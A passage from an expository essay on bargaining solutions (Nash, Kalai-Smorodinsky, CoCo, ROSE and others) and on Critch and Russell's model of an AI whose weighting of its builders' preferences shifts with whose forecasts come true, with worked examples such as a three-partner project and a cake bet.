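Independence also protects the partners from the padding that distorted the results of normalisation. Plan S made P win under both range and variance normalisation, but it has no effect on the Nash solution. Critics find the axiom odd because negotiators often use plans that favour them as bargaining chips, offering to drop an extreme demand if the other side drops one too. Under the Nash solution, a party could lose every such plan and still get the same deal, as long as that deal remained available.

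### Equal fractions of the best possible gain

In *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975) proved that a different set of four axioms also leads to a unique solution for two people. They replaced independence with monotonicity, which roughly requires that a party doesn't lose out when the available deals become better for it. Their rule finds the most each party could gain over its fallback without pushing the other below its own. It then gives both parties the same fraction of their maximum gains, and makes that fraction as large as possible.

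The maximum gains in the example are 10 for Ana, 6 for Ben and 7 for Chloe. The highest fraction of these that all three can reach is 60 percent, which would give them 6, 3.6 and 4.2. But Ben can have 5 without taking anything from the others, so a version for three parties raises the smallest fraction as far as possible and then lets anyone have more if that doesn't reduce anyone else's gain. The result is P with probability 1/5 and Q with probability 4/5, worth 6 to Ana, 5 to Ben and 4.2 to Chloe.

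The two rules give similar results here, but a new option can change one result and not the other. Suppose engineers find a plan T that is worth 11 to Ana and nothing to the others. The Nash solution stays the same. Under the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, Ana's maximum rises from 10 to 11, so equalising the fractions requires giving her more, and the chance of P rises from 20 to about 25 percent. The group would never agree to T itself. Whether its discovery should still help Ana depends on whether one thinks her best case gives her a legitimate claim to more.

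Neither rule takes account of how intensely anyone cares. A partner who is nearly indifferent to what the AI does has as much influence as one whose life's work depends on it, because both rules avoid interpersonal comparisons. The problem is less serious when the partners bargain over many issues together rather than separately, because each can give way on what it cares about least in return for concessions elsewhere.

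### How much depends on the fallback

If *a* is Ana's fallback and *c* is Chloe's, the Nash solution in the example gives P the probability

*p* = (5 + 4*a* − 5*c*) / 40,

as long as the best lottery still involves only P and Q. With both fallbacks at 0, this is 1/8. If Ana could get 4 by working alone, it would rise to 21/40. Ana could then expect 7.625, and Chloe's expected utility would fall from 4.5 to 2.9, although the plans and everyone's opinions of them would be the same as before. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule would also move towards Ana, raising the chance of P from 20 percent to about 48 percent.

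The fallback is harder to identify when an AI is supposed to serve everyone than when companies negotiate, because most people have no separate project to return to. A commenter raised this problem in response to *Deep Democracy as a promising target for positive AGI futures* (John, 2025), which favours an AI that pursues a compromise between everyone's values. The comment describes two groups with different worldviews who have to choose between options A and B. One group cares about suffering everywhere, and the other cares only about what happens locally.

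| Fallback | Option | Gain for the global worldview | Gain for the local worldview | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status quo | A | 2 | 10 | 20 |
| Status quo | B | 4 | 6 | **24** |
| Worst possible outcome | A | 10,002 | 12 | **120,024** |
| Worst possible outcome | B | 10,004 | 8 | 80,032 |

B wins if the parties start from the status quo, and A wins if they start from the worst possible outcome. In both cases, the global worldview prefers B by 2 points and the local one prefers A by 4. But measured from the worst outcome, the global worldview's gain is so large that 2 points hardly change it in percentage terms, while 4 points are still a large part of the local worldview's gain. Starting from a catastrophe therefore reduces the influence of the party with the most to lose from it.

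No obvious fallback avoids this kind of problem. Anyone who likes the fallback has a lot of bargaining power, because almost any change will look like a loss to them. If the fallback is that humanity has no future, people who think it would be better if nobody were born may reject every plan. If it is the status quo, people who are content with the present can do the same. The commenter's team had a similar problem when it divided a budget between worldviews. It first assumed that without a deal, each worldview's share would be spent as that worldview recommended. By every worldview's standards, this was better than any compromise. Setting the fallback to a neutral zero instead produced compromises, but by the standards of many worldviews, these were still worse than keeping their own share. One reply conceded that, with many people involved, the designers may have to sacrifice someone's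 interests or one of the rule's attractive properties.

Another proposal, for an AI with many users, uses two rounds of bargaining, the first starting from a fallback in which everyone dies. In that round, the AI treats each user's preferences as if everyone else's experiences were already as that user would like them, so users can't use their influence to change how other people live. The result becomes the fallback for the second round, in which users' full preferences count. Someone whom many others want to see punished would start the second round from a tolerable life instead of death. The method still depends on the designers' choice of the first fallback.

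### Threats

A party can improve its position by making the fallback worse for somebody else. Suppose that Ana could sabotage Chloe's other business if the talks failed, without hurting herself, leaving Chloe with −2 instead of 0. By the formula above, the chance of P rises from 1/8 to 3/8. Ana's expected utility rises from 5.625 to 6.875, and Chloe's falls from 4.5 to 3.5. Ana never has to carry out the threat, since the partners still reach a deal.

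Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, extended his theory to situations like this. Each party first commits to what it will do if the talks fail, and the two commitments together determine the fallback. The parties then bargain as before. Each chooses its commitment to get a better bargain, so the ability to do harm becomes bargaining power. Nash also assumes that the parties would carry out their threats even when doing so no longer served any purpose.

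### The CoCo value: cooperate, then settle the conflict with a payment

The cooperation/competition (CoCo) value applies this reasoning to games in which players have no agreed fallback but can pay each other. Adam Kalai and Ehud Kalai developed it for players whose utility is proportional to money, which gives them a common unit. Any game between two such players can be split into a cooperative game, in which each receives half of their combined payoff, and a competitive game, in which each receives half of the difference between their own payoff and the other's. Their interests are identical in the first game and opposed in the second, and each player's payoffs from the two add up to their original payoff.

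To calculate the CoCo value, the players find the actions that give them the largest combined payoff and divide that payoff equally. They then work out who would win the competitive game, and by how much, if both played it as well as possible. The loser pays the winner that amount.

Two hot-dog sellers, for example, can each work at a beach or an airport. The beach has twice as many customers, and one seller, Maya, is twice as efficient as the other, Tom. Alone at the beach, Maya would make $200 and Tom $100. Alone at the airport, they would make half as much. If they choose the same place, each makes half of what they would make there alone. Their best joint plan is for Maya to take the beach and Tom the airport, which brings in $250, or $125 each if they split it equally. In the competitive game, both go to the beach, where Maya makes $100 and Tom makes $50. Half of that difference, $25,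 is added to Maya's equal share and subtracted from Tom's, so she ends up with $150 and he ends up with $100. To reach this split, Maya makes $200 at the beach and pays Tom $50 to stay away, and he makes another $50 at the airport.

With more than two players, the CoCo value treats every possible team as one side in a contest against everyone else. It then divides the proceeds by the Shapley value, which pays each person the average amount they add when people join a group in random order. An extension covers cases without money. It takes exchange rates between the players' utilities from the trade-offs available at a proposed agreement, then calculates the CoCo division as if utility could be transferred at those rates. The proposed agreement is a solution if this division gives back the same agreement. Harsanyi reached this general solution in 1963, and the Nash solution is the special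 case in which every party must consent and the fallback is fixed.

The CoCo value always gives the largest possible total, and a player never loses by gaining a new action. It is the only rule with these properties and several other reasonable ones. But the competitive game rewards players for inventing ways to hurt each other. Diffractor's *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)* gives the example of a player who acquires an action that costs nothing to use and that the other player would pay $1,000 to avoid. This can increase the first player's lead in the competitive game by $1,000, and that player then receives half of the increase, $500, for not using the action. A joint AI project that set its terms this way would encourage members to build weapons before negotiating.

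Diffractor traces the problem to the property that gaining new actions never hurts a player. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver whose car has no steering wheel, through no fault of their own, will do well because any sensible opponent will swerve. If the car then gets a steering wheel, the opponent can reasonably ask the driver to swerve some of the time. The extra option has made the driver worse off. A rule that prevents this has to treat a deliberate threat like an unavoidable danger.

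The first fix Diffractor considers is to require the fallback to be an equilibrium, so that no party can rely on a threat it would regret carrying out. But most games have many equilibria, some much better for one side than others, and this requirement doesn't determine which one to use. With more than two parties, a team's worth is also unclear, because it depends on whether the outsiders cooperate or fight among themselves.

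One reader pointed out that agents who commit to a policy in advance may really mean to drive straight ahead in Chicken, so their threat isn't empty. The same reader worried that parties might change their own preferences before the talks to get a better equilibrium. Another suggestion was to use whatever happens when negotiations fail as the fallback, but if the parties always reach a deal, nobody finds out what that is.

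### The ROSE value: payment without blackmail

A later proposal from the same series of posts is the ROSE value, short for "random-order surplus extraction". It is easiest to follow when only one side can act. Suppose a landowner can use a field in one way that earns him $41 and his neighbour nothing, or in another that earns him $30 and her $40. He could also burn tyres on it, which would earn him nothing and cost her $100. She can do nothing except pay him.

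Under the ROSE value, she pays him just enough to make the jointly better use worth his while. That takes $11, plus a cent to break the tie, and leaves him with $41 and her with $29. The tyres make no difference, because he has no reason of his own to burn them. Under the CoCo value he would get $55.50 without the tyres and $85 with them, and she would end up $15 out of pocket. For games with one active side, the ROSE value is the only rule that meets five conditions:

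- It wastes nothing.
- It gives each side at least what that side can guarantee itself.
- It never penalises the active side for having more options.
- It ignores duplicate options.
- It ignores a costless power to destroy the other side's utility.

One reader objected that this is hard on honest suppliers, because a baker who has already baked a loaf and would otherwise throw it away gets only one cent for it. The reply was that the baker and customer should agree on a price before he spends a dollar on ingredients. His alternative is then to keep the dollar, so she would pay $1.01. The price depends heavily on when the parties negotiate, and partners who had already paid for their share of an AI would be in the position of the baker with the finished loaf.

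When both sides can act, a coin toss decides who leads. The leader chooses an action and pays the follower the minimum needed for a helpful response. The follower then offers to move to the best joint plan, guarantees the leader the same amount as before and keeps whatever is left. Each side's ROSE value is its average payoff over the two orders.

If Maya leads, she goes to the beach. Tom would make $50 in either place, so a cent is enough to get him to choose the airport, and she gets $200. If Tom leads, he takes the beach. Maya would make $100 in either place, so she accepts a cent to work at the airport, and he gets $100. She then proposes that they swap places, which raises their total from $200 to $250. She gives him his $100 and keeps $150. On average she gets $175 and he gets $75, so she pays him $25 to stay away, half as much as under the CoCo value. He loses the part of the payment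 that depended on his ability to hurt her business.

A device that destroys any amount of a rival's money, whatever the rival does, has no effect on the ROSE value, because it reduces what the rival could earn alone and what the two could earn together by the same amount. Conditional threats still work. If Maya could ruin Tom only when he did something she disliked, his alternatives would get worse while the plan she wanted stayed as good as before, so he would accept less. Her gain from such a threat is limited by what the plan is worth to her, however much she could harm him. If both sides had perfect conditional threats, the result would be close to a coin toss for outright victory.

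The first attempt to extend the rule to more parties used the Shapley method, which can leave someone with less than they could secure alone. In one example, the residents of a shared house bargain with a bomb that counts as a player. The bomb gets 0 if it explodes and −1 if it doesn't, so one dollar would be enough to stop it from exploding. Under the Shapley method, almost every team would rather the other side paid, so the bomb doesn't get its dollar and explodes. The second and final version puts the parties in a random order of initiative. Each can extract a surplus from those who come later, taking into account what those later parties would demand from one another. This gives everyone at least what they can guarantee themselves.

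When every party must consent to a deal, as with Ana, Ben and Chloe, the fallback matters less under ROSE. In the two-party case, it limits how much the other side can demand, and making it worse changes the agreement only if it affects that limit. Both parties also do at least as well as they would by drawing lots to decide whose favourite deal to adopt, which the Nash solution doesn't guarantee. In the example, Ben and Chloe both like R best, so the draw would select P one time in three and R two times in three. It would be worth 5.67 to Ben and 5 to Chloe, compared with 5 and 4.5 under the Nash solution.

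The theory still has gaps. Some bargaining problems have several ROSE solutions, so the parties have to bargain again over which to use. Nobody has proved that a solution always exists when the parties can't pay each other. The inventor of ROSE has since reported another rule that provably resists conditional threats, but said it still needed much work.

Partners may also disagree about which rule is fair, and Yudkowsky suggested a way to limit the damage. Suppose you think an even split of $100 is fair and someone offers you $40. If you always accept, you encourage low offers, and if you always refuse, you both get nothing. But if you accept with a probability just below 5/6, the other person can expect slightly less than $50 and would have done better to offer you half. You would still reach a deal most of the time. With a superintelligence, though, failing to reach a deal could lead to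 a race, so even a one-in-six chance of failure could be dangerous.

### Bargaining without a preference for coin tosses

The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky rules both conflict with the view that an AI should maximise expected utility. Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, prove that no ranking of lotteries that obeys the expected-utility axioms can always place either rule's choice first. In their proof, two people each want the whole of something. Both rules choose an even coin toss over giving it all to either person, but an expected-utility maximiser cannot rank a toss above both of its outcomes. The same conflict appears in the three-partner example, where the Nash solution is a lottery between P and Q that has a higher product than either plan.

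Diamond raised this problem for Harsanyi's theorem. Partners who use a bargaining rule can deal with it in the same way, by holding the lottery before the AI starts. The proof matters more if the AI is supposed to act as a permanent arbitrator with consistent preferences.

In *Rational Bargaining*, Peitler (2024) looks for a rule that such an arbitrator could follow. Peitler keeps what the two older rules have in common: Pareto optimality, scale invariance, even treatment of symmetrical parties and a weak form of independence. Under the weak form, the parties can ignore a missing deal only if its absence leaves everyone's best possible gain unchanged. Two more conditions come from expected utility theory. A deal that was best before lotteries became available must still be among the best afterwards, and any lottery between two best deals must also be among the best.

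Only one rule meets all these conditions. It scales each party's utility so that the fallback is 0 and the party's best possible deal is 1, then maximises the sum. To see why with two parties, suppose one deal gives them 1 and *x*, where *x* is less than 1, and another gives them *x* and 1. Symmetry requires the rule to accept both deals. It must then accept every lottery between them, including those that favour one party. All of these have the same total, so only the total can matter, and weak independence extends this to other sets of deals. Peitler and Schlag derive the same rule differently and recommend it for bargaining because it ignores outcomes that some party would veto.

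This is range normalisation applied only to deals that everyone would accept. In the example it chooses R with certainty, while the Nash solution gives R no chance. It also responds more abruptly to changes in the fallback. If Ana could get 4 alone, the choice would switch from R to P, again with certainty, and Chloe's utility would fall from 7 to 1. When two risk-neutral people divide a dollar, the rule treats every division as equally good, including one that gives one person everything, whereas the Nash solution splits the dollar in half.

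Peitler argues that people like coin tosses mostly for reasons that a good arbitrator can accommodate. They may value being treated alike in public, want a way to break ties or distrust the person deciding. Peitler sets these reasons aside by imagining an unbiased arbitrator who tosses the coin in secret. Peitler also cites the American Arbitration Association's report that it decides clearly in favour of one side in more than 94.5 percent of its cases. That is weak evidence when applied to partners in a joint AI, because one side in a legal dispute may simply be right, whereas Ana and Chloe just want different things. The secret coin is a better argument, but it doesn't answer Diamond's objection, since even a secret toss gives both people a chance.

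To make the rule usable when an arbitrator doesn't know the parties' utilities, Peitler designs a procedure in which everyone proposes a deal and states how good it is for each party, on a scale from 0 to 1. If all the proposals match, the deal goes ahead. If there are two different ones, the parties vote in turn on the one with the higher total. A party that rejects it gets a chance to choose any deal it likes, with a probability equal to the score the proposal gave that party, and otherwise there is no deal. Exaggerated claims therefore fail, because if the proposal gave Chloe a score of 0.8 for something worth only 0.5 to her, she would reject it and take the 80 percent chance of choosing her own deal. The procedure assumes that the parties know one another's utilities even if the arbitrator doesn't, which may be true of business partners but is doubtful for rival states.

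### Which compromise do people prefer?

*Intuitions of Compromise* (Moore, Choi and Levine, 2024) tested whether people favour the larger sum of benefits or the larger product. Adults in the United States chose the "best compromise" from three hypothetical health department proposals affecting three groups of equal size. Each proposal would shorten waiting times, shorten journeys, lengthen lives or cut the cost of a visit, by amounts that could differ between groups. In one scenario, one proposal would save one group $1 per visit and the other two $101 each, while another would save every group $51. The first has the larger sum (203 against 153), but the second has a product 13 times as large.

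The main test used 18 scenarios in which the two rules disagreed. Each appeared in four versions, one for each kind of benefit, and three people answered each version in each condition, for 216 answers per condition. Depending on the condition, participants saw a bar chart whose area represented the sum, boxes whose volume represented the product, both, or only the numbers.

| Chart shown | Larger product | Larger sum | Remaining proposal |
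|---|---|---|---|
| Area (sum) | 165 | 26 | 25 |
| Volume (product) | 145 | 38 | 33 |
| Both | 158 | 24 | 34 |
| None | 116 | 37 | 63 |

The product beat the sum in every condition, and its lead was largest when people saw either a chart that might have been expected to favour the sum or both charts together. Without a chart, the product got 54 percent of the answers and the sum got 17 percent. People seem to have found the bare numbers difficult, though. When both rules recommended the same proposal, between 64 and 76 percent of people chose it with a chart, but only 42 percent did without one, not far above the 33 percent expected from guessing.

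Many of these choices could reflect a simple dislike of leaving one group with almost nothing. Moore and colleagues tested this by comparing the product with a sum that subtracts a penalty for inequality, and with a rule that maximises the smallest benefit. Participants favoured the product over both when the rules disagreed. The researchers don't suppose that people multiply in their heads, and how people reach these answers is still unknown.

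How often the sum and product rules disagree depends on the setting. They disagreed in 0.8 percent of scenarios when every benefit was 1, 51 or 101, but in about 17 percent when benefits could be any whole number from 1 to 101. In a large collection of everyday moral dilemmas, they disagreed in about 15 percent of cases.

Ana, Ben and Chloe face the same kind of disagreement between P, which has the largest sum, and Q, which has the largest product. The experiment suggests that outsiders would call Q the better compromise. But the participants compared dollars with dollars and years with years, so they did not face incomparable scales, and none of the groups could walk away or threaten another. Their answers are evidence for sharing gains fairly evenly from a common starting point, but not for the part of the Nash solution that would more than quadruple the chance of P because Ana had a good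 project of her own.

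## An AI whose priorities shift when its builders disagree about facts

Harsanyi's theorem and the Nash solution both assume that the parties agree on the probabilities. The builders of a powerful AI may disagree about, for example, how fast a rival is advancing or how dangerous a new technology is. Critch proved that such partners would do better not to give their AI fixed weights for each party's preferences, and *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) developed the argument. Under a Pareto optimal policy, the AI shifts weight over time toward the parties whose forecasts come true.

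In this model, each party has its own utility function and its own beliefs about how the world works and what the AI will observe. Before the AI observes anything, the parties choose a policy, which is a plan for what the AI will do after every possible series of observations. Each party judges policies by its own utility function and beliefs, and those judgments determine which policies are Pareto optimal.

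### A bet on the colour of a cake

Alice and Bob own a robot that is about to receive a cake. It can give the whole cake to either of them or give each of them half. Each of them values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0. Neither cares about the colour, but Alice is 90 percent sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90 percent sure that it will be green. Each knows what the other thinks.

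Splitting the cake gives each of them 20. They could agree instead that Alice gets all of it if it is red and Bob gets all of it if it is green. Alice then expects 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 0 = 27, and Bob, using his own probabilities, also expects 27. Both prefer this bet to an equal split, although one of them will end up with nothing.

A robot with fixed weights can't carry out the bet. Suppose it gives Alice's utility a weight of *r* and Bob's a weight of 1 − *r*. Giving Alice the whole cake scores 30*r*, giving it to Bob scores 30(1 − *r*), and splitting it scores 20. Whatever the colour, Bob gets everything if *r* is below 1/3, Alice gets everything if it is above 2/3, and they share the cake if it is in between.

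With fixed weights, the robot can base its choice on the colour only when two options tie. At *r* = 1/3, splitting the cake ties with giving it all to Bob, so Alice gets at most half and can't expect more than 20. Likewise, Bob can't expect more than 20 at *r* = 2/3. Every choice of fixed weights therefore leaves at least one of them worse off than the bet does.

### Why a Pareto optimal policy maximises a weighted sum

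The proof is easiest to follow on a graph where each policy is a point. The horizontal axis shows Alice's expected utility, calculated with her beliefs, and the vertical axis shows Bob's, calculated with his. The bet is at (27, 27) and the equal split is at (20, 20). A policy that gives Alice the whole cake if it is red and splits it if it is green is at (29, 18).

Lotteries between two policies fill in the straight line between their points, so the reachable points form a solid shape with straight edges and no dents. If a policy is Pareto optimal, no reachable point is better for both parties, so the policy's point lies on the upper right edge of the shape. Because the shape has no dents, one can draw a straight line through that point with the whole shape on one side of the line.

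The slope of the ruler gives the weights. If the ruler drops two units for every unit it moves to the right, one unit for Alice counts as much as two for Bob, and no reachable point has a higher weighted sum than the points along the ruler. Every Pareto optimal policy therefore maximises

*a* × (Alice's expected utility, by her beliefs) + *b* × (Bob's expected utility, by his beliefs)

for some weights *a* and *b*. The converse also holds when both weights are above zero, because any change that helped one party without hurting the other would raise the sum. The argument never requires the two parties to use the same probabilities.

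### How observations change the weights

The weights *a* and *b* are fixed, but they apply to the whole policy as the parties judge it beforehand. To see what the robot does with a red cake, split the sum by colour. Alice thinks red has a probability of 0.9 and Bob thinks it has a probability of 0.1, so the part of the sum that depends on the robot's plan for a red cake is

*a* × 0.9 × (Alice's utility) + *b* × 0.1 × (Bob's utility).

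The plan for a green cake has no effect on this part, so the robot can maximise the two parts separately. If the weights start equal, they become 9 to 1 in Alice's favour once the robot sees red. Giving her the whole cake instead of half adds 10 to her utility and takes 20 from Bob's. This is worthwhile whenever her weight is more than twice his.

The bet maximises the sum for any ratio of starting weights between 2 to 9 and 9 to 2, so Alice and Bob could bargain over the weights within that range without changing what the robot does.

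With a longer series of observations, the same step applies each time. A party's current weight is

(starting weight) × (probability the party gave to everything the AI has observed so far),

where the probability takes into account what the AI itself has done. In judging how much an action will help a party, the AI uses that party's own beliefs, updated on the same observations. If everyone has the same beliefs, every weight is multiplied by the same number, the ratios never change, and Harsanyi's fixed weights return as a special case.

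The calculation has the same form as Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs given new evidence. The AI acts as if it were unsure whether it lived in a world where Alice is right about the facts and it should serve her utility, or one where Bob is right and it should serve his. Critch points out that this link between facts and values is a fiction that makes the mathematics work. Alice gets the cake because Bob accepted the bet, not because her good forecast gives her a moral claim to it.

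### A bet between the three partners

Ana, Ben and Chloe can gain in the same way. Suppose they disagree about whether fusion power will soon be cheap, and the AI will find out before it has to choose a plan. Ana puts the chance at 80 percent, Ben at 50 and Chloe at 20. The answer doesn't affect how much they like plans P, Q and R. With equal starting weights on their original scores, the AI will carry out P if fusion turns out to be cheap and R if it doesn't.

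| Agreement | Ana expects | Ben expects | Chloe expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan Q | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| P with probability 1/8, otherwise Q (the Nash solution without a bet) | 5.625 | 5 | 4.5 |
| P if fusion is cheap, otherwise R | 8.2 | 5.5 | 5.8 |

All three expect more from the bet than from plan Q or the Nash solution. Ana and Chloe expect to gain the most because they disagree the most. Members of a project therefore expect more from it when their views of the future are very different than when they think alike. That could help persuade rivals to share an AI instead of racing.

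But Ana and Chloe can't both be right about fusion. If it turns out to be cheap, Chloe will get 1. If she could have run a small project alone that was worth 2 to her, she would still have signed, because she expected 5.8 from the contract. But after losing the bet, she would want to leave. Critch and Russell accept that such bets make negotiations more likely to succeed only if the parties remain willing to honour the contract afterwards. They leave open how the AI should deal with parties that keep some control over it.

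### How quickly a party can lose its influence

Small differences in forecasting skill compound into large differences in weight. Suppose the AI makes ten observations, and one party gave each a probability of 0.6 while another gave each 0.5. Each observation multiplies the ratio of the first party's weight to the second's by 1.2, so ten observations multiply it by about 6.2. After fifty such observations, the factor is about 9,000.

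That assumes the likelier event happens every time. If events with a stated chance of 60 percent happen 60 percent of the time, the better forecaster sometimes loses weight too, and a typical run of six hits and four misses shifts the ratio by a factor of only about 1.2. At the same rate, a hundred observations shift it by a factor of about 7.5, and a thousand by more than 500 million. A powerful AI could make a thousand observations very quickly. If the parties' forecasts later converge, the weights stop changing but don't return to their starting values.

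Desai, Critch and Russell built a small agent of this kind in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (2018). The agent crosses a grid towards one of two goals. One party wants it to reach goal 1 and believes every move succeeds. The other wants it to reach goal 2 and believes the ground is icy, so that one move in five slips to a neighbouring square.

On ground without ice, the agent first headed for goal 2. After eight moves without a slip, it turned and went to goal 1. Each successful move had multiplied the relative weight of the party that expected no ice by 1/0.8, or 1.25, so eight moves multiplied it by about 6. On icy ground, the agent slipped on its first move. The party that expected no ice had given a slip zero probability, so its weight fell to zero and could never recover. If that party had allowed even a 1 percent chance of a slip, its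 relative weight would have fallen by a factor of 20.

The researchers also estimated how well the losing party would expect to do at each step if it still trusted its own model. On the ground without ice, the party that wanted goal 2 stayed hopeful until the agent turned, and then its expectations fell sharply. The researchers warn that a party in this position may be tempted to end the cooperation. The experiment confirms that an agent can follow the rule, but the parties were simulated and could not leave.

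A party that dreads ending up with nothing has some protection, because its utility function will include that dread. If half a cake were worth 28 to Alice and Bob instead of 20, both would prefer an equal split to the bet, and the robot would split the cake even if the weights were 9 to 1. A shift in the weights changes what the AI does only when the parties consider the bet worth the risk. The protection fails for an overconfident party, who is also the most likely to lose, because someone certain of winning sees no risk in staking everything.

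Before the cake arrives, everyone expects to gain influence. By their own odds, Alice and Bob each expect to hold 82 percent of the total weight, on average, once it arrives.

### What the parties know and what they report

Critch's theorem requires the parties to know one another's beliefs and still disagree. This is a demanding condition, because learning that someone disagrees is often a reason to reconsider. If Bob has seen evidence that Alice hasn't, she should want to see it before she bets against him. Critch suggests that she might give up some of her weight in exchange for his information, but leaves the design of such trades to future work.

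*Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (Mongin, 2015) gives an example of how people who don't share information can agree on something false. An urn holds many black balls and a few white ones. Two people each draw a ball, put it back and tell nobody what colour it was. An observer then asks them whether the number of white balls drawn is odd or even. Anyone who drew a white ball will think the number is probably odd, because the other ball was probably black. If both people give this answer, both must have drawn white, so the number is even. An AI that took their beliefs at face value would be confidently wrong, although the two could have quickly corrected each other by sharing what they drew.

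The parties may also lie about what they believe, and the cake example shows that they can gain by doing so. In a report published by the conference that accepted the 2018 paper, NIPS (2018), one referee thought the rule removed the problem of cheating, reasoning that each party gains by supplying an accurate model of the world.

Suppose the starting weights are equal and Alice falsely says that red and green are equally likely. If the cake is red, the weights become 5 to 1 in her favour, so she still gets all of it. If it is green, they become 9 to 5 in Bob's favour. He needs a ratio above 2 to 1 to get the whole cake, so the robot splits it. By her real beliefs, Alice now expects 29 instead of 27. Bob expects 18, less than he would get from sharing. Alice gains because she had more weight than she needed when the cake was red, and the lie moves some of it to the green case, where she would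 otherwise have lost.

Another referee doubted that people would be willing or able to state their beliefs precisely enough for the rule to work. The referee also thought that many would choose a fair deal over a Pareto optimal one that favoured the other side.

### Agreement for contradictory reasons

Many economists would object to the bet even if everyone were honest. Mongin calls an agreement "spurious unanimity" when people prefer the same option for conflicting reasons, and argues that such agreement gives an outsider no reason to prefer that option. He imagines a poor country that could build a bridge to a richer, faster-changing neighbour. Some of its people want to modernise and expect the bridge to end their old way of life, while the rest want to keep that way of life and expect the bridge only to make it more convenient. Everyone wants the bridge, but an international organisation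 deciding whether to pay for it learns little from their agreement, because at least one group is wrong about what the bridge will do.

*Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) gives the example of two gentlemen who agree to fight a duel. Each values winning at 1, calling it off at 0 and losing, which is fatal, at −5, so each wants to fight only if he is more than 5/6 sure of winning. Both can want the duel only because their beliefs about who will win contradict each other. The paper concludes that the gentlemen's agreement can't justify the duel, but not that society should forbid it.

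The objection matters because unanimity is the premise that leads to a weighted sum. Mongin describes a theorem about an observer who tries to respect all the unanimous preferences of people with different beliefs, while maximising expected utility with a single set of beliefs. Under certain technical conditions, the observer has to adopt one person's probabilities or one person's utilities outright. Critch's AI avoids this result because it keeps each party's beliefs separate and uses them only to judge how well that party will do.

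Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler avoid it by weakening the unanimity premise instead. They require society to respect shared preferences only when everyone agrees on the probabilities involved. Society must then combine people's beliefs into one set of probabilities and, separately, add up their utilities with fixed weights. A robot that followed this rule with equal weights would split the cake, because a split has a total utility of 40 and any other division has a total of 30. After seeing red, the robot would still rely nine times as much on Alice's view as on Bob's when making further predictions, but it would continue to serve both equally.

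Partners who worry about losing control might prefer this arrangement because it rewards accurate forecasts with influence over the AI's beliefs but not its goals. However, Alice and Bob each expect to be 7 units worse off under it. The arrangement can also go wrong when people have private information. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) objects that the restricted premise can force society to follow a shared preference that everyone would give up after pooling what they know, as the two people with the urn would. Letting people have a range of probabilities instead of exact ones doesn't remove the difficulty. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) proves that even when everyone has the same range, respecting all their tastes can conflict with the paper's version of the unanimity principle.

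*No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2013) proposes a less drastic test. It counts a change as an improvement only if everyone involved prefers it and there is some single belief under which they would all still prefer it. For example, an inventor is 90 percent sure that her company will succeed, while an investor puts the chance at 30 percent. He pays the costs in return for half the profits. Their deal passes because both would want it at either of those odds, so it doesn't depend on their disagreement.

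The cake bet fails the test because Alice would prefer it to an equal split only if the chance of red were above 2/3, and Bob only if it were below 1/3. The fusion bet also fails when compared with plan Q, since Ana would need the chance of cheap fusion to be above 4/9 and Chloe would need it to be below 1/3. But it passes when compared with having no deal, because P and R are both better than nothing for everyone. The partners could therefore still sign the bet under this test, even though it wouldn't count as better than plan Q.

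The test is practical because it doesn't require anyone to know what the parties really believe. But its result depends on which possibilities they list. If someone adds a possibility that nobody takes seriously, in which the bet brings everyone eternal bliss, the bet will pass because there is a belief that would make it attractive to everyone if they all held it.

### Should the parties be free to bet?

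Duffie (2014), in *Challenges to a Policy Treatment of Speculative Trading*, defends bets between consenting adults. He imagines two investors who still want to trade even though they know that they disagree only about the odds and that they can't both be right. If nobody else is harmed, he sees no convincing reason to stop them. He also questions why differences in belief should count for less than differences in taste, since both are personal and we often can't tell from people's choices which is responsible. Alice's choices would look the same if she thought red and green equally likely but enjoyed red cake nine times as much as green. A robot that gave weight to a taste for red cake but not to a belief that red was more likely would treat identical behaviour differently.

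Crès and Tvede (2018), in *Regulation of trades based on differences in beliefs*, prove that a regulator who follows three rules can't ban any bet that both sides want:

- Allow every trade between people who have the same beliefs.
- If several such trades are allowed separately, allow them side by side.
- If two unrelated trades are allowed side by side, allow each of them alone.

Suppose Ann and Bill want to bet on the price of oil. Cai, who shares Ann's beliefs, would lose money if the price fell, and Djal, who shares Bill's, would lose money if it rose. The regulator must let Ann insure Cai and Bill insure Djal, and must let both deals happen together. But all four would end up with the same amounts if Ann bet with Bill instead, while Cai and Djal insured each other. By the third rule, the regulator must allow Ann and Bill's bet even if Cai and Djal drop out.

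The third rule is open to doubt. Without Cai and Djal, the trade insures nobody and is only a bet. A regulator might reasonably allow the four-way trade because it provides insurance but object to the bet alone. The No-Betting-Pareto test breaks the second rule instead, because no single belief would make both Ann and Bill want their side of the trade.

Partners in a joint AI can also answer Mongin in a way that his international organisation cannot. The organisation has to decide for itself whether a bridge would be good, so it needs its own reasons. Alice and Bob's robot acts for them under a contract, and what matters to them is whether each would sign it. Mongin applies his argument even when there is no uncertainty. If everyone knew that the bridge would bring both modernisation and convenience, and each group wanted one and tolerated the other, he would still deny that their agreement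 bound an outsider. A partner who accepted that reasoning as an objection to a contract would have to reject most compromises, because people with different goals usually support a deal for different reasons.

Duffie's defence is weaker when a bet affects people who didn't make it. He sets harm to third parties aside and agrees that it can justify regulation, for example when speculation endangers large financial firms. If two governments let a superintelligence's priorities depend on which of them forecasts better, the losing government's citizens bear the loss, including those who never shared its confidence in its forecasts. People in other countries are also exposed to the bet, though they had no chance to take either side.

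## Coherent extrapolated volition and its parliament of delegates

Alice and Bob's robot judges every plan by their beliefs, even when one of them is badly mistaken. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that a superintelligence should first correct such mistakes and then act only where people's improved wishes agree. It would also count the wishes of everyone alive, including people who never had a chance to negotiate.

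### What the AI extrapolates

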